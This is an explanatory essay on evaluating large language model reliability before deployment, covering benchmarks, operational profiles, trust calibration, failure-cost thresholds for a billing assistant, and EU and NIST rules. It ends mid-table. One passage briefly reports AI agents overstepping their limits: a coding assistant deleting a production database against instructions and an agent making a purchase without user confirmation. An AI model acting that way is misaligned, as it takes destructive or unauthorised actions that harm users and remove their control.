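# Evaluating the reliability of large language models before deployment

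## Benchmark accuracy and dependable behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that a developer has trained to continue text, first on a very large collection of writing and then, in most products, on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it responds usefully to questions and instructions. Companies and public bodies use these models to answer customers, summarise records and draft documents, and most of them did not train the model they use. Such an organisation, called the deployer, adds its own instructions and documents to a developer's model and has to decide before using the combination whether it will behave dependably in the intended job. Reliability evaluation means gathering evidence for that decision.

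The most readily available evidence is usually a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for marking the answers, such as multiple-choice questions with an answer key or programming problems with automatic checks. Accuracy is the share of tasks the model gets right. In *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Kumar and Mishra (2025) treat accuracy as the most basic measurement because, they argue, no other strength can make up for poor predictions. They also consider accuracy insufficient evidence for real applications, where people type noisy, unstructured text and the mix of inputs drifts away from the model's training data.

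An average accuracy doesn't show which answers a model gets wrong, which a deployer would want to know. A model that scores 90% on a hundred questions about household bills gets ten wrong. If those ten all concern refunds, the company can send refund questions to its staff and let the model handle the rest. If they follow no visible pattern, it has to check every answer or accept the errors. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives the extreme example of a model that chooses between two options and is right only half the time, as a coin toss would be. If the model is mostly right on one recognisable kind of case and mostly wrong on another, a user who knows the pattern can tell when to follow it, which is impossible with a coin. On this account, people who want to trust a model's correctness want access to the pattern that separates its right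 answers from its wrong ones.

A single run of a 100-question benchmark cannot distinguish a model that always fails the same ten questions from one that fails any question one time in ten. Most services have the model pick each next word partly at random, so the same question can draw different answers. If a customer gets a wrong answer and asks again, the first model will repeat the mistake, while the second will probably answer correctly. However, with the second model, two customers who ask the same question may get different answers from the company.

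Users may also fail to notice a model's errors. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Zhou and colleagues sorted the answers of several GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models into correct, avoidant and incorrect. The versions that developers had adapted to follow instructions were correct more often and more consistent across prompts. They also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that looked plausible, and the human participants overlooked some of the errors, especially on difficult questions. Those models are now old, but the comparison shows that accuracy can rise while the remaining errors become more convincing.

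### Reliability, robustness, safety and security

Long before language models existed, engineers defined reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a stated amount of use under stated conditions. They quantify it as a probability. The American standard definition of 1991, reproduced in *Software Reliability Theory*, is the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. Zhao argues that a probability is appropriate even though software does not wear out, because the assessor does not know which inputs trigger a failure or which inputs future users will enter. Reliability is therefore a property of a system in a particular use. Two companies running the same model can have quite different failure rates because their customers ask different things.

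*Software Reliability Theory* defines a failure as occurring when the user perceives that the program has stopped delivering the expected service. This older definition fits language models badly, because a user who believes a wrong answer doesn't notice any failure. Zhao therefore distinguishes the failure from the procedure that detects it, which engineers call the oracle, because the oracle can miss failures or flag acceptable answers.

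Kumar and Mishra complain that researchers share no standard definition of robustness. Their own working definition includes factuality, fairness, safety and resistance to attack, as well as steadiness under rewording. A definition this broad does little to help a deployer find out what went wrong. A narrower and more useful definition of robustness is the degree to which performance holds when inputs or surroundings differ from those first tested. Zhao defines safety as freedom from intolerable harm. Security is the protection of systems and assets against threats, including deliberate attackers.

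A billing assistant that Zhao uses as an example helps distinguish these four. The assistant reads a restricted summary of the customer's account and the company's policy documents, answers questions about bills, and can recommend that a person take over, but it cannot change anything in the account. If it answers "Why was I charged twice?" correctly but goes wrong when a customer writes the same question in hurried, misspelt English, it lacks robustness. How much this reduces its reliability depends on how many customers write that way. At a company whose customers tap ready-made questions in an app, the reduction may be close to zero.

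Suppose the assistant often breaks off and asks people to try again later. It is unreliable, but it harms nobody as long as the matter can wait. Another assistant might handle 9,999 conversations out of 10,000 well and disclose a stranger's account details in the remaining one. Most service managers would accept that failure rate, but no privacy officer would call the assistant safe. Security also involves fraudsters, who may write messages specifically to draw out account details. Ordinary customers never write such messages, so an assistant can perform perfectly in a test on ordinary traffic and still be vulnerable. Attackers adapt their inputs to the defences they meet, as Zhao points out, and their success rate need not follow the frequencies of normal use. Security claims therefore need their own adversarial tests.

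Dependable performance is hard to achieve even in ordinary use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares, a subject any airline should expect questions about. Pan and colleagues hold that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a specification of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. They argue that average benchmark accuracy measures capability, and they cite a study of AI agents by Rabanser and colleagues to show that measures of capability cannot establish consistent performance over time.

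### Trust and trustworthiness

How well a machine works is only one of the reasons people come to depend on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews what psychologists and engineers had learned about this. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Because trust is an attitude, a person can trust a machine without relying on it, for instance when switching it on is more trouble than doing the job by hand.

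Too much trust and too little are both harmful. Lee and See describe pilots who let an autopilot fly their Airbus A320 into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours because of a faulty navigation system before it ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. An evaluation that only makes people more confident may therefore leave them worse off. It should match their confidence to what the system can do, preferably for each function separately. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that tracks the separate parts of a system. The billing assistant's manager might then trust it on due dates and distrust it on refunds, which a single overall score would give no basis for doing.

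Trustworthiness is the corresponding property of the system. Jacovi and colleagues define it in terms of a contract, an explicit or implicit commitment about how a model will behave in a given context. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of fulfilling that contract. On this definition, no one can judge whether a model is trustworthy without first specifying the contract, such as quoting the current tariff correctly or treating customers of different backgrounds alike.

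Trust in a system is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who believes a model's predictions because the interface looks polished. This inference may be right fairly often, since well-funded teams tend to produce both good interfaces and good models. But the user would trust the model just as much if someone secretly made its predictions worse and left the interface alone, so the trust is unwarranted even when the model is excellent. Evaluators can test whether trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust the system, then degrading it or replacing it with one that is always right, and measuring again. The more people's trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

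A benchmark score can warrant trust in a model if the evaluation cases match those the user will bring later, so that only a system able to do what the user relies on it for could pass. Someone who cannot follow a model's reasoning, or does not know what sound reasoning on the topic would look like, has to judge the model by its behaviour. Jacovi and colleagues describe this kind of trust as fundamentally trust in the evaluation scheme. A deployer who picks the top model in a public ranking is assuming that the ranking's tasks are representative of its own. If they are not, the model could get much worse at the deployer's job without any change in its score, and the deployer's trust is unwarranted, like that of a user who trusts a model because of its interface.

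### Finding faults and accepting a system

Whether test cases match later use depends a good deal on why testers chose them. Software engineers distinguish debug testing from operational testing. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, use the term debug testing for probing a program for defects so that programmers can remove them. The tester picks inputs that seem likely to cause failures. In operational testing, the tester feeds the program inputs in the proportions expected in real use (the operational profile) and sees whether it fails. This is done to find out whether the program is reliable enough for its purpose, which is why Zhao calls it acceptance testing. He compares debug testing to driving lessons, in which the instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, and operational testing to a driving examination,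 in which the examiner wants to see something like everyday driving.

The number of faults that testers find can be a very poor measure of how reliable the delivered software is. A fault is a flaw in the program, while a failure is an occasion on which the program does not do its job. Zhao reports that in Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers the rate by 1/5, or 0.2, which is ten times as much. Zhao offers this only as an illustration that adds up rates, but the arithmetic does not depend on anything peculiar to IBM.

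Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, report a related and more surprising result from two releases of a major commercial system with many hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that then caused almost no trouble in operation. This was probably because testers had tested those modules thoroughly and removed their faults, but there were no data on testing effort to confirm it, and Fenton and Neil do not claim that other systems would behave the same way. Still, anyone who ranked the modules by the faults found in testing would have misjudged which ones were likely to fail in operation.

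Looking for faults is still worthwhile. Frankl and colleagues compared mathematically how reliable a program is after debug testing and after operational testing, once programmers have repaired every failure the tests exposed. They found that each method does better in some cases. Debug testing does well if testers guess correctly where the serious faults are, while operational testing depends on knowing the real pattern of use. The analysis assumes that a program always gives the same output for the same input, which a language model often does not, so the general lesson applies to language models better than the particular results do. It also weighs a fault only by how often it causes a failure, not by the consequences. A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years has a negligible effect on reliability, but it may be intolerable for safety if the failure publishes every customer's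 account.

People who build benchmarks look for tasks that current models get wrong, because a test on which every model scores close to 100% no longer separates them. The resulting hard benchmarks are useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses, but their failure rates are a poor guide to failure rates in use. Suppose half of a benchmark consists of ordinary billing questions, on which a model errs 1% of the time, and half consists of intricate disputes, on which it errs 19% of the time. The model scores 90%. A company whose customers bring ordinary questions 98% of the time will see errors in about 1.4% of cases, while a specialist team that spends 60% of its work on intricate disputes will see them in 11.8%.

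Benchmarks can support a decision to accept a system. Zhao, who presses the distinction harder than most, says that calling a test a "benchmark" does not determine its purpose. The results count as evidence of reliability if the tasks cover the intended use, if someone has sampled them in the proportions of that use or can justify a correction for the difference, and if there is an explicit criterion of failure and a statement of the statistical uncertainty. The correction can be quite simple. In the made-up case, the company only had to weight the two error rates by its own traffic. It could do this because the benchmark's makers reported the rates separately and, by assumption, its customers' questions resembled those in the benchmark. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of use that the benchmark leaves out. If a fifth of the customers write in Welsh and the benchmark has no Welsh in it,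 the company cannot calculate the error rate for Welsh questions from the benchmark results.

Jacovi and colleagues also see an advantage in constructed test sets. Records from live use are the most realistic evidence, but nobody controls what they contain. A test designer can choose cases for one contract, such as equal performance for customers of different races, and test it far more precisely than everyday traffic can. They also require that the labels be correct, that the cases be representative for that contract, that the world not have changed much since the cases were collected, and that a good result on the chosen measure imply that the system can keep the contract.

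Public benchmarks seldom come with an argument that they meet these conditions for a given deployer, and their makers could hardly provide one, since they don't know who the deployer's customers are. The deployer knows or can find out, and can make its own benchmark from a random sample of its billing conversations, marked by people who know the tariff. That is a much better basis for deciding whether to let the assistant answer customers.

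## What the people who rely on an evaluation need from it

Suppose the company with the billing assistant marks such a sample and finds a failure in 3% of the conversations. The engineer who maintains the assistant will want to know what to change. Her manager has to decide whether to launch it, and the 3% helps only if someone has worked out how much harm a failure does. A customer who has just read the assistant's explanation of a late fee needs to know whether to believe it before he pays, and an average is little help with that.

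### Engineers looking for a cause

An engineer can change the model, its written instructions, the settings that control how randomly it picks words, or the search step that fetches company documents for it to read (retrieval). A failure rate helps her only if she can connect the failures to one of these parts. Many teams can't make that connection. When van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, 17 described difficulty turning evaluation results into improvements. The paper's title, *Results-Actionability Gap*, is their name for this problem.

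The interviews, held between February and May 2025, lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees included engineers, designers, data scientists and marketing staff at firms ranging from fewer than five people to more than 500. Most used a developer's model as it came instead of training their own. Two of the researchers coded three transcripts separately, compared their codes and built a shared codebook for the rest. The sample is small and came largely through professional networks, and the interviewees described their own practice, which nobody observed. The count of 17 therefore can't be used to estimate how common the problem is across the industry, but it does show that people in very different firms got stuck at the same point.

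Some results were too vague to act on. One team gave a chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising, although it had not seemed so to the developers. They accepted the criticism but could not tell from it whether to change the tone of the instructions, shorten the replies or rearrange the conversation.

Other results were exact but hardly more useful. A low score can come from the instructions, the model, the retrieval step, or an interaction between parts. One data scientist described having to develop a separate set of tests to find the cause. Another interviewee complained that a score of 4.6 out of ten is very hard to improve if nobody knows what caused it. Teams in this position sometimes rebuild the product from scratch. If the results arrive late in development, they may launch with the known faults and never return to fix them.

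Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. For the billing assistant, an engineer could rerun the failed conversations with the correct tariff document pasted in by hand. If the answers are then right, the retrieval step is probably to blame. This is sound advice for a fault in a single part, but it will miss faults that disappear only when two parts change together. The interviewees described such faults.

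One team in the study started instead from the outcomes it wanted to prevent, using a safety engineering method called system-theoretic process analysis. It derived requirements from those outcomes and tied every test to a requirement. When a test fails, the team knows which requirement the product has broken. It may still have to search for the part responsible, but it doesn't have to debate whether the failure matters.

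Twelve of the interviewees began with informal trials that they called vibe checks, in which someone tries the product and judges whether the answers feel right. A designer of a creative-writing assistant did this in a large spreadsheet, giving marks out of ten. Larger firms also rely heavily on manual testing. Van der Maden and colleagues cite research at Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which manual testing took up 76.6% of teams' effort.

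Earlier researchers treated this reliance on human judgement as a stopgap until better measures were available, but Van der Maden and colleagues call it a necessary adaptation to systems whose quality is hard to define. The interviews partly support their view. Informal trials evidently help people discover what they ought to measure, and one interviewee turned his own likes and dislikes into written criteria. But the study did not compare the faults found in these trials with those that customers later encountered, so it can't show how many the trials miss. The trials also don't produce the failure rate that the manager needs.

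### Managers and buyers deciding whether to accept a system

An interviewee who worked on the governance of case-management software asked, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?" Groundedness is the degree to which the retrieved documents support the answer. Her team chose this measure because her colleagues objected to it least. When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered, and she got only a promise to watch the trend.

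A manager can avoid this by writing down, before the test, what she will do for each possible result. She might launch the assistant on its own if the failure rate is below one threshold, have staff check every answer if it is between that and a second, higher threshold, and hold the assistant back if it is above both. Choosing the two thresholds is difficult. Some interviewees could not say whether 40% was a good result. Another team reported an F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error in one number, because it wanted a single figure that people could understand even if they didn't know what an F1 score is.

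Buyers often have even less to go on, because they are comparing models they have not yet tried on their own work. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers, about how the city selects language models. The interviewees widely regarded raw benchmark scores as uninterpretable and struggled to tell what a number on a public ranking would mean for their own project. Even the technical staff were unfamiliar with particular benchmarks such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Interviewees also said that raw scores would incline them to choose the top-scoring model over one that might do the job equally well and better suit the city's other aims.

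The city responded with a public overview of more than 30 models. It rates each model from 1 to 5 on factuality (whether the model answers correctly) and honesty (whether the model acknowledges what it doesn't know), and also shows social bias, energy use and cost. Honesty was added to the original list after discussions with an advisory board of city staff, who said they could accept a model that fails to answer as long as it is open about its limits.

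The ratings are much easier to read than a score of 88% on MMLU, and they make it harder to overlook a cheaper model that is nearly as good. But they don't give a failure rate for any job the city does. For factuality, Samson and colleagues saved computing by using shortened benchmarks of 100 selected questions each, which test general knowledge. A department that wants help with letters about parking permits can use the overview to draw up a shortlist, but it needs to try the candidates on its own letters.

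Official guidance on testing gives little help with interpreting results. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, published a best-practice document on how to run automated evaluations, but interpreting their results is outside its scope. A manager or buyer can work out some of what the results mean with arithmetic.

### How often a system can fail and still be worth using

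Let p be the probability that the system fails on a task, g the gain from each success and L the loss from each failure, both measured against doing without the system. An average task then brings in (1 − p)g − pL. Use pays as long as this is above zero, which means

p < g / (g + L).

If each correct answer saves the billing company $5 of staff time and each wrong one costs it $500 in refunds and lost business, the company breaks even at a failure rate of 5/505, or about 1%. The assistant that fails 3% of the time would lose the company about $10 per conversation.

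Now suppose a member of staff reads every answer before the customer sees it. The reviewer costs c per task and catches a share r of the failures. A caught failure brings neither gain nor loss, because the reviewer stops it and someone handles the question as before. The average value of a task becomes (1 − p)g − p(1 − r)L − c, and use pays if

p < (g − c) / (g + (1 − r)L).

With a reviewer who costs $1 a task and catches 90% of failures, the limit is 4/55, or about 7%. The same assistant, failing as often as before, now earns the company about $2.35 per conversation.

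Review saves prL and costs c, so with these figures it is worth paying for only if the system fails more than about once in 450 tasks. A deployer with good evidence that its assistant fails less often than that would do better to remove the reviewer.

That evidence has to be considerably stronger for unattended use than for use with a reviewer. If the true failure rate is 3%, a test of 100 conversations will find no failures about one time in 20. A manager who takes this as proof that the rate is below 1% will launch an unattended assistant that loses money. The same result would do no harm if she were deciding whether to use the assistant with a reviewer, because 3% is below the 7% limit for that use.

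Mistakes in marking matter more at the lower limit too. An answer key that is wrong on one task in a hundred introduces an error as large as the failure rate the company can tolerate. A reviewer also keeps collecting evidence after the launch, because she can record every failure she catches. Without her, the company may hear of a failure only when a customer complains.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which a group of Princeton University researchers sent to the US standards agency, also distinguishes assisted from unattended use. According to the comment, an agent (a language model that takes actions through software tools) with 90% accuracy may be suitable for helping a person but inadequate for working alone. Whether it is suitable depends on the costs. In the billing example, a 10% failure rate is too high even with a reviewer. If a failure cost only $100, the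 limits would be about 5% without a reviewer and 27% with one, so the agent would be suitable only with a reviewer, as the comment describes.

The reviewer's 90% is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it:

| Share of failures the reviewer catches | Highest failure rate at which use pays |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7.3% |
| 80% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 1.0% |
| 0% | 0.8% |

A reviewer who catches only one failure in five gains the company nothing, since the limit is the same as it would be without her. The assistant with a 3% failure rate is worthwhile only if she catches about three-quarters of its failures. That may be hard to sustain, because she will read about 32 good answers for every bad one, and the bad ones may look just as plausible. A deployer can measure her catch rate by slipping known wrong answers into her queue and counting how many she stops. Without this measurement,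 an evaluation covers the model but not the reviewer, who is also part of the system the company intends to run.

The formula also uses the average loss, which can hide rare but very expensive failures. If 99 of every 100 failures cost $5 each and the other costs $49,505, the average is still $500 and the limit still about 1%, but a small company might not survive the expensive failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps the severity of harm out of its overall reliability score because an average could make an agent look good even if it behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the rest. The paper recommends treating safety as a separate constraint that a high score elsewhere can't offset.

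### Users and the people affected

The calculation so far counts only the deployer's losses. A customer who pays a fee he doesn't owe also loses money, and the company may never find out. If such losses bring the total cost of a failure to $2,000, the limit for unattended use drops from 1% to 0.25%. The company has no financial reason to apply the lower limit unless customers complain, leave or sue.

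Unreliability was the most common concern among Claude users interviewed for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. It came up in 26.7% of interviews, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3% and loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. During one week in December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview with a version of Claude, and it received 80,508 interviews from 159 countries. Claude also sorted the answers, and an interview could count towards several concerns. Rabanser and colleagues cite the result as a sign that concern about unreliable systems is widespread.

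The numbers are impressive, but the participants chose to take part, and all of them already used one company's product. People who had given up on language models because of their mistakes were presumably less likely to participate, as were people who had never tried one. The survey also can't establish how often the systems were wrong. Its category of unreliability covers invented facts and false citations, but also the complaint that checking the answers takes so long that it defeats the purpose of asking, which concerns c in the formula. When no one reviews the answers before they reach the user, the user either checks them, unpaid, or uses them unchecked.

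Such a user would benefit from information that arrives with the answer. This could be a warning that the assistant often misreads refund cases, or a confidence signal that actually separates right answers from wrong ones. A link to the relevant clause of the tariff makes the answer easier to check, even if the failure rate stays the same. If the assistant answers that it doesn't know, the user loses only the time spent asking, which is why Amsterdam's advisory board was right to separate honesty from factuality.

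The people affected by an answer are often not the ones who asked for it. In Amsterdam, Samson and colleagues also surveyed 429 users of the city's internal chatbot. They put quality and factuality first by a large margin and gave much less weight than the advisory board did to inclusion, which the board took to mean that a model responds consistently whatever a person's gender, religion or origin. Samson and colleagues did not investigate why, but they suggest that users focused on finishing their tasks may be less aware of the wider risks. It may also matter that civil servants notice wrong answers in their own work, while any bias in those answers affects residents they may never meet.

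A resident in that position has to decide whether to accept a decision or contest it. She needs to know that a system took part in the decision, how often the system goes wrong in cases like hers, and how to reach an official who can correct a mistake. An average over all residents could hide a much higher failure rate for people who write in poor Dutch. Samson and colleagues recall SyRI, a Dutch welfare-fraud system that was not a language model. A court held that it violated the right to privacy because its workings were so opaque. In healthcare, one of van der Maden's interviewees warned that a single wrong word could negate the rest of a clinical report. The clinician might catch the error, but if nobody did, the patient would live with the result.

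### Developers and regulators

A developer deciding whether to release a model can't work out a tolerable failure rate the way a deployer can, because the model's future users will have very different things to gain and lose. An error that is trivial in a party invitation might be ruinous in a contract. The developer therefore needs results for many kinds of use, with the severity of failures reported separately from their frequency. The developer can then release the model generally, restrict what the model may do, or warn deployers against particular uses.

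Rabanser and colleagues list several failures that show why an evaluation should measure more than accuracy. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses advice that would have had them break the law. A benchmark that records each of these as one failed task gives it the same weight as a badly formatted reply. Rabanser and colleagues propose measuring four things besides accuracy: consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's confidence indicates its success) and the severity of any harm.

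A developer releasing an update also needs to know which tasks it breaks, because deployers have already built products on the old version. Average accuracy can rise even if some tasks that used to work now fail. A list of those tasks would reveal the problem, and might lead the developer to keep the old version available for longer.

Regulators have to decide whether to investigate a system, order changes or leave it alone, usually from evidence the company has produced about itself. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that governments without well-designed evaluations may depend on incomplete, misleading or selectively reported results. If a company runs ten evaluations and submits only the three best, the regulator will get the wrong impression even if all three are accurate. A full list of the tests the company ran, with the version and settings used in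 each, would do more to correct this than a more precise estimate from the three.

### What the rules entitle them to

The European Union's AI Act gives some of these parties a legal claim to information, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or to assess creditworthiness. An assistant that explains bills would normally fall outside this class. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that state the level of accuracy the deployer can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that may affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for the groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. Article 15 requires the system to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout its life.

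Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name. A bank that builds a loan-screening tool on someone else's language model would normally be the provider of that tool, and would have to produce the figures itself. Neither article entitles the loan applicant to see those figures. Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer to explain a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, but that explanation covers only the one decision and does not give the system's failure rate.

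None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The first were due in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

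Article 15 doesn't define "appropriate" with a number. The details are to come from harmonised standards, technical documents that turn the law's requirements into specifications. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them for ten areas, including accuracy and robustness. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise.

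The draft standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is unfinished. The Serbian standards institute's project record, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2025), lists 6 January 2026 as the close of the comment period, and no approved version appears to have followed by early October. The record describes high-level requirements that apply across sectors, with a method for adapting them to particular uses, so the standard is unlikely to tell a bank what failure rate is acceptable in loan screening.

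The draft may be published sooner than usual, with some known objections still unresolved. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI standards that pass the public enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the drafting committee will deal with the comments in the next version. So far CEN and CENELEC have approved one standard written for the Act, EN 18286 (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026). It covers quality management, the procedures by which a company controls its own work. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, lists it as applicable from 14 October 2026.

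In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. It is mainly for technical staff at deployers, developers and outside evaluators. NIST released it as a draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*), and it still appears to be a draft. The centre that wrote it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). NIST has also published a statistical companion, AI 800-3, and started a programme that tests models on data withheld from their developers (MeriTalk, *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*).

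In its comment on AI 800-2, the Princeton group asks NIST to name reliability as a separate evaluation objective, alongside capability. Evaluators would run each task several times, vary the wording and conditions, and report how often the system failed and how severe the failures were. The group points out that NIST's framework for managing AI risk already lists "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI. The researchers designed the metrics they recommend, and they call their findings preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks. But the case for a separate objective doesn't depend on those metrics, because a deployer choosing between assisted and unattended use needs to know how often the system fails in the deployer's own work and how serious those failures are.

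The second NIST draft addresses the deployer's problem more directly. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST published the draft on 7 August 2026 and closed comments on 6 October, so its contents may still change. It is also voluntary.

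An American buyer who wants the right to test a system has to get it by contract. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, proposed a clause that would give the government rights to evaluate the AI systems it buys, including for bias, truthfulness and safety. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the agency is also working with NIST on testing in real federal workflows. A company buying a billing assistant can ask its supplier for a similar right, but it has much less bargaining power.

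## Specifying the use and what counts as a failure

A reliability evaluation begins with a written claim about who will use the system, what would count as a failure and how rare failures must be. Settling these points before seeing any results makes it harder to redefine failure afterwards to suit the score.

Zhao drafts such a claim for the billing assistant. The company accepts a named version of the assistant for billing-dispute conversations only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of those conversations end in a serious failure. The claim covers customers whose disputes follow a described pattern, and it expires after a set period or when the service changes beyond stated limits. Zhao invented the numbers as an illustration and doesn't recommend them for any real service.

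### The parts of the billing claim

The unit of use is one conversation about one dispute. It starts when a customer raises a new dispute and ends when the assistant gives an adequate answer, the assistant passes the case to a person, the customer gives up, or the conversation reaches a fixed limit. The choice of unit changes the failure rate. If each reply has a 0.5% chance of containing a serious mistake and mistakes occur independently, about 2.5% of five-reply conversations will contain a serious mistake. A buyer who mistakes the supplier's rate per reply for a rate per conversation will expect only about a fifth of the failures that customers encounter.

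The claim also has to include a rule for scoring each ending. This matters most for escalation, because an assistant that passed every dispute to a person would meet the 2.5% limit by never giving wrong advice, but it would be useless. A company that treats escalation as acceptable therefore also needs a limit on how often it happens.

A serious failure in Zhao's example is one of severity 3 or higher. Such failures might include giving materially wrong advice about a bill, disclosing private account information, or telling a customer that a dispute is resolved when it isn't. An awkward phrase would rank lower. The company needs written examples for each level, so that two people rating the same conversation give it the same level. Because serious failures are counted together, an assistant that disclosed account details in 2% of conversations and made no other mistakes could pass. A company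 would probably want a separate, much lower limit for disclosures.

The threshold should be based on what failures cost. If each successful conversation saves the company $5, as in the earlier calculation, and each serious failure costs $195, the company breaks even at a serious failure rate of 2.5%. If a serious failure costs $500, a 2.5% threshold would be too lenient for an assistant working without a reviewer.

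The 95% refers to the strength of the evidence. In Zhao's example, the tests give an estimated failure rate of 1.8%, but the data are compatible with rates up to 2.9%, the upper confidence bound. Because this bound is above 2.5%, the company doesn't accept the assistant. The true rate could still be acceptable, and a larger test might show whether it is.

Finally, the claim specifies a version of the whole service, including the model, its written instructions, the settings that control randomness, the retrieval step, any filters and the assistant's permissions. A change to any of these may call for a new assessment. The company should record the version of its marking instructions separately, because stricter marking can raise the measured failure rate even if the assistant behaves as before.

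### How often each kind of demand occurs

The "described pattern" of disputes is the operational profile, written as a probability for each demand. A demand is one unit of use, here one conversation. If P(d) is the share of use that consists of demand d, and f(d) is the probability that the system fails on it, the overall failure probability is

p = Σ P(d) × f(d),

where the sum runs over all the demands in the profile. For a conventional program that always responds to an input in the same way, f(d) is either 0 or 1. For a language model it usually lies somewhere between, because customers word the same request differently and the model's answers vary.

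The effect of the profile can be large. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, tested four models on two sets of reading-comprehension questions, among other tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9% correctly on BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. A user whose questions are 90% like BoolQ and 10% like RACE-H can expect about 87% correct answers:

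0.9 × 90.9% + 0.1 × 55.2% = 87.3%.

With the proportions reversed, the figure is about 59%. Nothing about the model has changed.

The difference grows if the user needs several correct answers in a row, which is how Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues express reliability. If the tasks are independent, with a fresh session for each, the first user has about a 26% chance of getting all ten answers right, and the second has about a 0.5% chance.

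A profile can also change which model is best. GPT-4o had the highest BoolQ score of the four, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% on BoolQ and 84.0% on RACE-H. On these figures, GPT-4o beats all the others only if more than about 97% of the questions are like BoolQ. If all the questions are like RACE-H, the best model is the older Claude Haiku 3.5, which scored 85.9% on that set. Differences of a point or two may be due to chance, but GPT-4o's shortfall on RACE-H is far larger.

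These mixes are only illustrations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no record of real use, so they simulated profiles from the sizes of the benchmark datasets. They say simulated profiles like these are unsuitable for real deployments. A deployer has to find out what its own users ask.

Before launch, the billing company can draw a random sample from its logs of disputes that its staff have handled, and have someone sort them by subject, language and circumstances. The categories should separate disputes on which the assistant is likely to have different failure rates. If late fees and duplicate charges turn out to be equally easy, they can be combined with little loss. Very fine categories leave too few cases in each to measure its failure rate.

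A random sample may contain very few of the rare disputes that would do the most damage. The company can deliberately collect more of them, then weight the results by how often such disputes actually occur. For small groups of customers, Zhao suggests partial pooling, which moves a group's estimate towards the average of similar groups, most strongly when the group has few cases. This makes the estimate more stable, but it can hide a real difference if the group is less like the others than the analyst assumed.

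Logs also leave out customers who gave up before reaching the company, and people may ask a machine questions they would not have asked staff. Zhao therefore proposes checking a profile by how well it helps predict what happens in later operation. The company should date the profile and revise it when the pattern of disputes changes.

Often the company can only give a range for some of the frequencies. Suppose it has these figures, which are made up:

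| Kind of dispute | Share of conversations | Serious failures | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
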